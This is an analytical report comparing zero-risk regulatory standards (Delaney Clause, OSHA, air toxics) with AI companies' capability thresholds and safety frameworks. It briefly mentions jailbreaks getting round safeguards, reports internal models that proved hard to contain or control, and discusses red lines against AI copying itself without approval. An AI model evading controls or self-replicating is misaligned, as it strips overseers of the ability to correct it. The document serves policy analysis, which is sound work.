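In 1987 the National Research Council estimated how much cancer risk four possible rules would remove from American food. Its committee had risk figures for 28 pesticides that the EPA knew or suspected caused tumours. Two of the rules covered all food, and two applied only if residues turned up in processed food. Within each pair, one rule allowed no cancer risk and the other allowed a lifetime risk of up to 1 in a million. If a pesticide failed on a crop, the EPA would ban it on that crop in any form.

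| Food that the rule examines | Share of risk removed if no risk is allowed | Share removed if 1 in a million is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and processed | 100% | 98% |
| Processed only | 55% | 35% |

Strict enforcement of the Delaney Clause, which amounted to a zero-risk rule for processed food, would have removed 55 percent of the risk, while a looser rule for all food would have removed 98 percent. The clause would have removed less because 45 percent of the risk came from foods that the EPA treated as having no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables. Processed foods carried only about 20 percent. The remaining 35 percent came from the raw forms of the crops used in processed foods, which the clause reached only because the EPA's policy was to withdraw approvals for the raw and processed forms together.

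Among rules with the same coverage, the zero-risk rule always removed more risk, although these figures are sometimes taken as a defeat for zero-risk rules. The clause's weakness was its narrow coverage. The better argument against a zero-risk standard is that it adds little once a rule covers all food. The looser rule would have removed 98 percent of the risk by ending 32 percent of the approved uses of these pesticides, while the zero-risk rule would have ended all of them to remove the last 2 percent. Ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80 percent of the total risk, so a regulator could remove most of it by banning only those uses.

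The committee also found that the clause could increase risk through substitution. Nine carcinogenic fungicides made up about 90 percent of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally swap one for another. If the EPA banned them one at a time, farmers might switch to a more dangerous one. The EPA had also used the clause to refuse new pesticides that were weak carcinogens, but had never used it to revoke an existing approval, so older and more dangerous products stayed on the market.

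All of these numbers come from a model. The committee assumed that every residue was at the legal maximum, and it ignored the benefits that might lead the EPA to keep a risky pesticide. Assuming maximum residues can produce absurd estimates. The EPA once estimated that the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancers a year through macadamia nuts alone, although most of the residue disappears before anyone eats the nuts. Meadows (1996) quotes the policy scholar John Wargo as saying that neither the EPA nor the academy behind the study knew how much cancer was caused by pesticides in food. A critic complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* that industry had funded and dominated the study. The committee expected its ranking of the rules to hold up better than its percentages. That seems right, because the clause doesn't cover milk, whatever the errors in the risk figures.

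### Why people pay extra for zero

Psychologists have found that many people like to eliminate one risk completely, even when they could prevent more harm by reducing several. For *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (1993), Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther asked people to rank clean-up plans for two waste sites, one causing eight cancers a year and the other four. Two of the plans would each prevent six cancers. A third would prevent only five, but would eliminate the risk at the smaller site. Forty-two percent of respondents ranked the third plan above at least one of the others.

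W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber had found a similar preference among shoppers in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (1987). They asked parents about an insecticide that caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 child poisonings for every 10,000 bottles. On average, the parents would pay $2.38 more per bottle to cut both figures to 5, and $8.09 more to cut them to zero. They therefore valued preventing the last five poisonings of each kind at $5.71, more than twice as much as preventing the first ten.

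A parent has sensible reasons to pay so much more to prevent the last five poisonings, even though someone who cares only about the number of poisonings does not. A parent who buys a harmless product can stop locking it away and worrying about it. The parent may also find "no risk" easier to believe than "5 in 10,000", which somebody had to estimate.

They are less persuasive for the waste sites. The respondents had exact figures, and completely cleaning up the smaller site would result in one more cancer case a year. People near the larger site would still have good reason to worry. A legislator who bans carcinogens in processed food but allows them in milk may be making the same mistake, although the experiments cannot show why Congress voted as it did.

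### Do strict mandates lead to fewer rules?

A strict law may also protect people less if its strictness discourages the agency from using it. Mendeloff (1981) argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* that this was happening with toxic substances. Suppose five chemicals each kill 100 workers, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. A rule that cuts exposure to one chemical by 95 percent prevents 95 deaths. Five rules that each cut exposure by half prevent 250, probably at a lower cost per death prevented, because the last reductions are usually the most expensive.

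Mendeloff thought strictness slowed agencies down because they needed more evidence to defend a strict rule in court, and industry nearly always sued. Industry had left only one major OSHA health rule unchallenged, the one on acrylonitrile, and that rule did not push exposure down to the lowest technically achievable level. Officials also hesitate to issue a rule that could shut down an industry. The EPA took almost three years to limit vinyl chloride emissions after scientists discovered that the gas caused cancer in people.

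According to Giovinazzo, the legal scholar John Dwyer called mandates of this kind "more symbolic than functional" in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), because Congress promised a risk-free environment without explaining how an agency could deliver it.

The EPA issued seven air toxics standards in two decades, which fits this account. According to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, environmentalists themselves fought for a deal in which they would accept controls based on the best available technology in return for a longer list of pollutants. But strictness was only part of the problem. In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, Graham (1985) also blamed the short deadlines that began once the EPA listed a pollutant, and the freedom Congress gave the agency to decide what to list.

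If strictness were the main reason agencies did so little, they should have done much more under laws that let them weigh costs. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA do so, yet by Mendeloff's own figures the agency had used it to regulate only three substances or groups of substances by 1981. In 1989 the EPA banned asbestos in 27 types of product under the Act. A federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991, partly because it thought the EPA had given too little weight to cost. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling 2002) points out that the agency did not ban another substance under the same section of the Act for at least ten years.

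In 2016 Congress told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and to consider cost only when choosing what to do about the risk. In 2024 the agency banned the one form of asbestos still imported into the United States. But Congress had also given the agency deadlines and new powers to demand test data, so the change in the role of cost may not explain the ban.

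Shapiro and McGarity (1989), in *Reorienting OSHA*, offer other explanations for why OSHA issued only 24 rules on specific substances in 17 years. The agency had too few scientists, and it had seven heads in that time, with the post vacant for more than two years in total. They also argue that employers facing a new OSHA limit have a reason to withhold data and sue, because they save money every month the limit is delayed. A company waiting for the FDA to approve a new drug, by contrast, supplies data quickly because it loses sales every month it waits.

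Mendeloff's argument that a strict mandate can frighten officials into inaction, leaving people exposed, applies when an agency has to act before a hazard becomes illegal. It applies less when a company needs approval before it can sell a product, because inaction then keeps the product off the market. The Delaney Clause could therefore block new additives without any effort from the FDA, but for decades it did not keep Red No. 3 out of food.

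Mendeloff admitted that his empirical case was "much weaker" than his conceptual one. The EPA issued far more air toxics standards after Congress rewrote the law in 1990, but Congress changed the strictness, the list of pollutants and the deadlines at the same time. Some of the new technology standards were also very demanding, so the main obstacle before 1990 may have been the duty to decide first what level was safe.

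### What changed when a court intervened

*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) provides the best evidence that the form of a law affects an agency's decisions. It examines EPA decisions on 245 uses of pesticides, 39 asbestos products and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. The law required the EPA to weigh costs against benefits for pesticides and asbestos, but not for air pollution. For each group, the paper estimates how much the EPA was willing to make society spend, in 1989 dollars, to prevent one case of cancer.

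| Decisions | Role of cost under the law | Implied limit on spending per cancer avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | EPA must weigh it | $49m |
| Pesticides, for workers who apply them | EPA must weigh it | $52m |
| Air toxics before the 1987 vinyl chloride ruling | EPA may not use it to decide what is safe, but did | $15m |
| Air toxics after the ruling, highest personal risk above 1 in 10,000 | EPA may not consider it | None detected |
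| Air toxics after the ruling, highest personal risk below 1 in 10,000 | EPA may consider it | $15m |

Before 1987, the EPA required less spending per cancer prevented under the law that was supposed to ignore cost than under the two laws that required it to weigh costs against benefits. Once the D.C. Circuit enforced the restriction on considering cost, cost no longer had a detectable effect on the EPA's decisions about the highest risks. In 1990, for example, the EPA required controls on benzene waste that cost $98m a year and prevented about one cancer every two years. The controls cut the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed neighbour from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000.

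Even then the EPA was not consistently strict. In 1989 it left the most exposed neighbours of underground uranium mines with a lifetime cancer risk of 3 in 10,000. According to the EPA's own figures, spending another $400,000 a year would have reduced that risk to 1 in 10,000 and prevented further cancers at a cost of about $2.7m each.

The comparison between laws is weak, because asbestos and pesticides often harm workers, while air toxics mainly threaten people living near a plant. Comparing decisions before and after the ruling is better, since the agency and the statute stayed the same. Van Houtven and Cropper also looked for a shift in the years just before 1987 and found none. But the mix of pollutants changed, 40 sources is a small sample, and the benefits are the EPA's predictions. The study is good evidence that the ruling made the EPA stricter, but provides little evidence of how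 many cancers the ruling prevented.

### What tables of cost per life can show

Critics of strict regulation often cite *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995), which compiled published cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8m for controlling toxins. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the same money to the most cost-effective ones, and Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder".

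Heinzerling checked the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up and found that the EPA had never put 79 of them into effect. The most expensive entry in the original survey, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99bn per year of life, was never even proposed. Dropping rules that were never in effect would free no money for vaccinations. Tengs answered that experts thought some companies had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling objected in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) that Tengs had still not disclosed which controls the experts meant or how widely they thought companies used them. It seems unlikely that many firms would voluntarily spend millions of dollars per life saved.

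Heinzerling also found that the follow-up counted some measures several times, and that both studies left out benefits such as preventing non-fatal illness and protecting wildlife. Her objection to discounting is more debatable. Tengs and Graham reduced future benefits by 5 percent a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. That makes cancer prevention look expensive, but some discounting is standard when costs come long before benefits.

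Even perfect figures of this kind would not show whether strict laws work worse than flexible ones, because the environmental category mixes both. Of its 90 measures, 50 came from the old air toxics law, which restricted the consideration of cost, and 31 came from the asbestos ban, for which the EPA had to weigh cost. The high median may reflect how hard it is to remove small amounts of a toxin from a large country, regardless of how the law treats cost.

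The follow-up study also gives little support to the idea that environmental regulation is responsible for 60,000 deaths a year. More than half of the possible gain in lives saved came from medicine. Less than 2 percent, or at most about 1,200 lives a year, came from moving money between the EPA's own programmes.

### The products nobody proposed

The largest effect of a ban may be that companies stop developing products they expect the government to refuse, but none of these studies measures it. No public record shows how many carcinogenic additives companies abandoned because of the Delaney Clause, how dangerous they were, or how useful they would have been.

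The number of cancers the clause prevented could be very large or very small, depending on how dangerous the additives it kept out were. Suppose it kept ten carcinogenic additives off the market, and 300 million people would have eaten each one. If each additive carried a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, keeping them out prevented 30,000 cancers. If each carried a risk of 1 in 100 million, it prevented 30. The general safety rule should have stopped the more dangerous additives anyway, unless the FDA had badly underestimated their risk.

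The losses are just as uncertain. The National Research Council expected strict enforcement to steer pesticide research away from carcinogens and probably to shrink it overall, but could not say by how much. It found few safer fungicides in development, although fungicides carried most of the estimated risk. This is only weak evidence that a ban would not force companies to invent something better, because the EPA had not yet revoked any old approvals under the clause, and companies had little reason to replace products they could still sell.

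## How are AI capability thresholds written, and have they held?

Food and aviation regulators judge products that a company has already designed. AI companies have tried to write safety rules for models that do not exist yet, because they cannot tell exactly what a new model will be able to do. Most use if-then commitments, in which a company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises that if a model has it, certain safeguards will be in place before the company goes further.

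For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then relies on classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

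At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. As written, this rule is noncompensatory, meaning that no benefit would justify going ahead. But each company writes its own thresholds, can amend them, and judges whether its own models exceed them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

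Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank.

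A year later Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one field, the tests were not designed to leave the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning well before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its revised policy of October 2024 extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the exact margin, because nobody could predict a model's abilities that precisely. Both changes were defensible, but each loosened a requirement that Anthropic had missed.

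The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards. Anthropic had developed better classifiers to meet that standard, and it has generally applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Also in May, however, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) than through theft.

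### Tests that could not settle the question

Under an if-then rule, someone must decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that a model could help a novice build a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

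Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Under the policy then in force, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

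Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company planned to do from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer at the highest threshold should be able to argue strongly that not even a hostile state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

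Its own plans are more modest, and it describes many of them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The first policy was meant to keep risk at an acceptable level whatever other companies did, while under the new one the company openly weighs risks against benefits.

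Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, the US federal government had little interest in regulating AI, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards by itself. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet occurred.

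*Time* magazine reported the change as Anthropic dropping its central safety pledge. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset. The insider replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably ("binding ourselves to the mast").

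Anthropic probably did not violate the wording of its policy, because it changed the text openly and by the permitted procedure. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that time approached. It could have kept the promise until a reckless rival appeared. The best argument for withdrawing it early is that a company that knows it will not keep a promise should say so before anyone relies on it.

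### When would Anthropic still delay a model?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to the policy page Anthropic updated on 2 December. Version 3.4 describes three situations involving competitors, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
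|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
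| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise lapses when a rival catches up, and the second does not apply if even one relevant competitor is careless. So Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race among companies with uneven safeguards, the case that most worries people. The policy still lets it pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

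The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

### The threshold that Anthropic has met

The threshold for automating AI research is meant to identify when AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. A company crosses it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

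The policy gives an example of what it means for the speed of progress to double. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the speed has doubled if developers achieve that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, since twice as much work may not produce twice as much progress.

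Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities, not researchers' output. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The July change makes sense if the purpose is to detect a runaway process, but it made the threshold harder to cross just as the company was getting close to it.

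METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that they had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. AI progress probably cannot be measured that finely.

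On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had reported, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration is sensible because a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished.

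But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the expected speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Crossing the threshold triggered a set of plans but did not require Anthropic to stop. The plans were to conduct ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and have other AI systems search them for signs of trouble, and check Claude's behaviour systematically. Crossing the threshold also means that an outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model.

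### Doubts inside the laboratories

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

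The report does not establish how many employees hold these views. But it shows a weakness in any threshold that only restricts release, because a company can cross the threshold and keep using the model for its own research.

Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art before using it to research more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve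 safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. But Anthropic presented these steps as voluntary, so they are better evidence of its managers' current caution than of the strength of its thresholds.

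In September, Amodei called for slower progress in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

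The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He also thinks that Anthropic's best practices remain "woefully inadequate", and that the company encourages its rivals to race by racing to stay near the front itself.

### If a rival goes first

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, such as the risk from models that other companies have already released. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new model may protect nobody. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow for this argument.

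The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. At "High" capability, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At "Critical" capability, it must also have them during development, and must halt further work until it has specified them. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm this, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

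These conditions are stricter than a right to match competitors, but if every company adopted them, each could still relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the most careless developer's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It also extended these reviews to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. In February 2025, the company had warned that some precautions do society little good unless other developers take them too, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs.

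This reasoning is dangerous because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose current models create a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and companies consider a release acceptable if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. A release that adds the full tenth takes the chance to 1.1 percent, and the next company measures from there. After ten such releases the chance is about 2.6 percent a year, and after 25 it is nearly 11 percent, even though every company has followed the rule. Chris Painter of METR raised a similar worry with *Time* about Anthropic's rewrite, warning that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

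Anthropic has two partial defences against this. If it relies on marginal risk when the industry-wide danger is high, it must publish how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. It has also fixed the baseline for one threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. The policy suggests judging what the team would otherwise need as if the best AI available were that of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot make the threshold harder to cross.

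### Low marks for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

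The scores measure companies' written frameworks, not their behavior, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework. They also hold AI developers to the standards of industries whose long accident records make numerical risk limits easier to set. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because the companies at Seoul had promised in principle to stop if they could not control the risk.

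### What the law forbids

Most of the new AI laws require companies to explain how they will manage catastrophic risk, but don't set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

| Rule | Does it forbid release above a level of risk? | Main duties for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It sets no fixed level, but regulators can restrict a model | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
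| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign, at a level each sets for itself | Define levels of risk and judge whether they are acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | No | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

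The EU AI Act's absolute standards apply to particular practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and not to how capable a model is. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act does not state how much risk may remain. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also agree to develop or release a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they have written themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

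California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with their own frameworks, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects enforcement also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document for such laws, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains largely voluntary.

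New York came closest to a real prohibition. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar prohibition, in 2024.

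An "unreasonable risk" standard would have allowed some risk, but a court or regulator, not just the company, would have had to decide how much was reasonable. Under the surviving state laws, by contrast, a developer can publish a framework with a lenient threshold, follow it exactly and release a dangerous model without breaching these duties.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits should make it harder for a company to claim compliance falsely, but an auditor can do little about a weak threshold that a company applies honestly.

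### Calls for red lines

Some campaigners want governments to set the limits themselves. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The bans they suggested included AI controlling nuclear weapons and AI copying itself without human approval.

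A ban on giving AI command of nuclear weapons resembles the ban on a named food additive, because a government can comply by refraining from a specific act. A ban on AI that can copy itself is closer to a capability threshold, because someone has to test for the ability, decide how reliable it must be to count, and detect it before the model uses it.

Governments were not close to a general agreement as the deadline approached. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year.

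## What would make an AI threshold hard to bargain away?

Legislators and courts have tried for decades to keep cost out of safety decisions, or at least to limit its role. The table compares the main standards they have used.

| Standard | What triggers it | Who can grant exceptions | How it changed | Did the core survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | A finding that an additive causes cancer | Only Congress | The FDA narrowed key terms; Congress took pesticides out | Yes, for fewer substances |
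| Workplace toxins | A significant risk to workers | OSHA, if a limit is infeasible | The Supreme Court added the significant-risk test | Partly |
| Hazardous air pollutants | The listing of a pollutant | The president, for two years at a time | Congress put a technology minimum ahead of the health test | Partly |
| Air quality limits | Evidence of harm to health | Congress, by extending deadlines | Presidents delayed or attacked new limits | Yes |
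| Endangered species | A federal action that threatens a species' survival | A committee of senior officials | Congress added exemptions; officials used the national security one in 2026 | Yes, outside the exemptions |
| ALARP | A foreseeable risk from work | Nobody, but an employer can prove gross disproportion | Ministers plan to define the test | Yes, so far |
| Nuclear "adequate protection" | A reactor licence | Nobody, on grounds of cost | A court separated the floor from improvements | Yes, but without a number |
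| Airliner certification | A failure that could destroy the aircraft | The FAA or Congress | Boeing put MCAS in a milder category; Congress lifted an alarm deadline | Yes, on paper |

The central rule survived in six of the eight cases. People more often got round a limit by changing what it covered, how officials tested compliance or when it took effect than by repealing it. AI companies can make such changes more easily because they usually write and apply their own thresholds.

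### Five ways round a limit

Redefining what a rule covers was the most common way to get around it. The FDA decided that industrial pollution in fish was not an "additive", and Congress later excluded pesticide residues too. AI thresholds can be redefined in the same way because they rely on vague phrases such as "significantly help". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "many models already" crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if its wording was taken at face value. Anthropic called that reading too literal and expected to revise the text. It had updated the threshold by August (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic adopted it after its models had arguably met the old threshold.

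A company can also leave a danger out of its policy. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy in February 2026, having never set a firm threshold for them. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for that ability.

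Changing the test can loosen a rule without changing its wording. The FDA determined how much of a carcinogenic drug could legally stay in meat by choosing how small a residue its test had to detect. An AI developer that runs its own tests can choose how many attempts a model gets and how much computing power it may use. In the simulated attack, models did up to 59 percent better with ten times the computing budget, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

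The D.C. Circuit refused to let the FDA exempt dyes whose risk was trivial. AI companies rarely call a risk trivial, but clauses about marginal risk, which depend on rivals' conduct, have much the same effect as such an exemption. These clauses are looser than the FDA's exemption, which had a fixed cut-off, because the baseline for marginal risk can keep rising. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards across the industry could weaken together.

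Postponement can weaken even a rule that everyone accepts. Congress lifted the deadline for better alarms on the 737 MAX, and the FDA left Red No. 3 in food for almost 35 years after ending its use in cosmetics. AI policies have a similar weakness when they promise safeguards without saying what they will be or when they will be ready. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to developing safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. A company may then reach a threshold before the safeguard exists, when it has a finished model and a strong commercial reason to use it.

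The most honest way to relax a strict rule is to amend it openly, as Congress did for endangered species in 1978 and pesticides in 1996. But Congress had to vote in public, while an AI company needs only its own approval. Anthropic lists four revisions of its policy in the four and a half months after version 3.0 took effect.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' policies and found 306 substantive changes to existing commitments. Three-quarters of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When a company published an account of its revision, readers could not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings from that account, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but its threshold for faster AI research no longer gives a doubling from 2020–2024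 rates as an example and mentions only "historical rates". AI models did much of the classifying and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Designs that could help

AI thresholds could follow American nuclear licensing, which sets a fixed safety floor and allows costs to be balanced against benefits only above it. An AI company would have to meet the floor however valuable its model was, but could weigh costs and benefits when considering further safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a similar proposal, which combines firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. The advantage is that people need to refuse trade-offs only where the danger is greatest.

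The drawback is that they will argue about where the floor lies, as American regulators did over reactor vents. A floor also settles whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) regards as an open question. Some established risk management methods let a reduction in one danger offset an increase in another. With a floor, a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen would fail even if it also prevented many cyberattacks.

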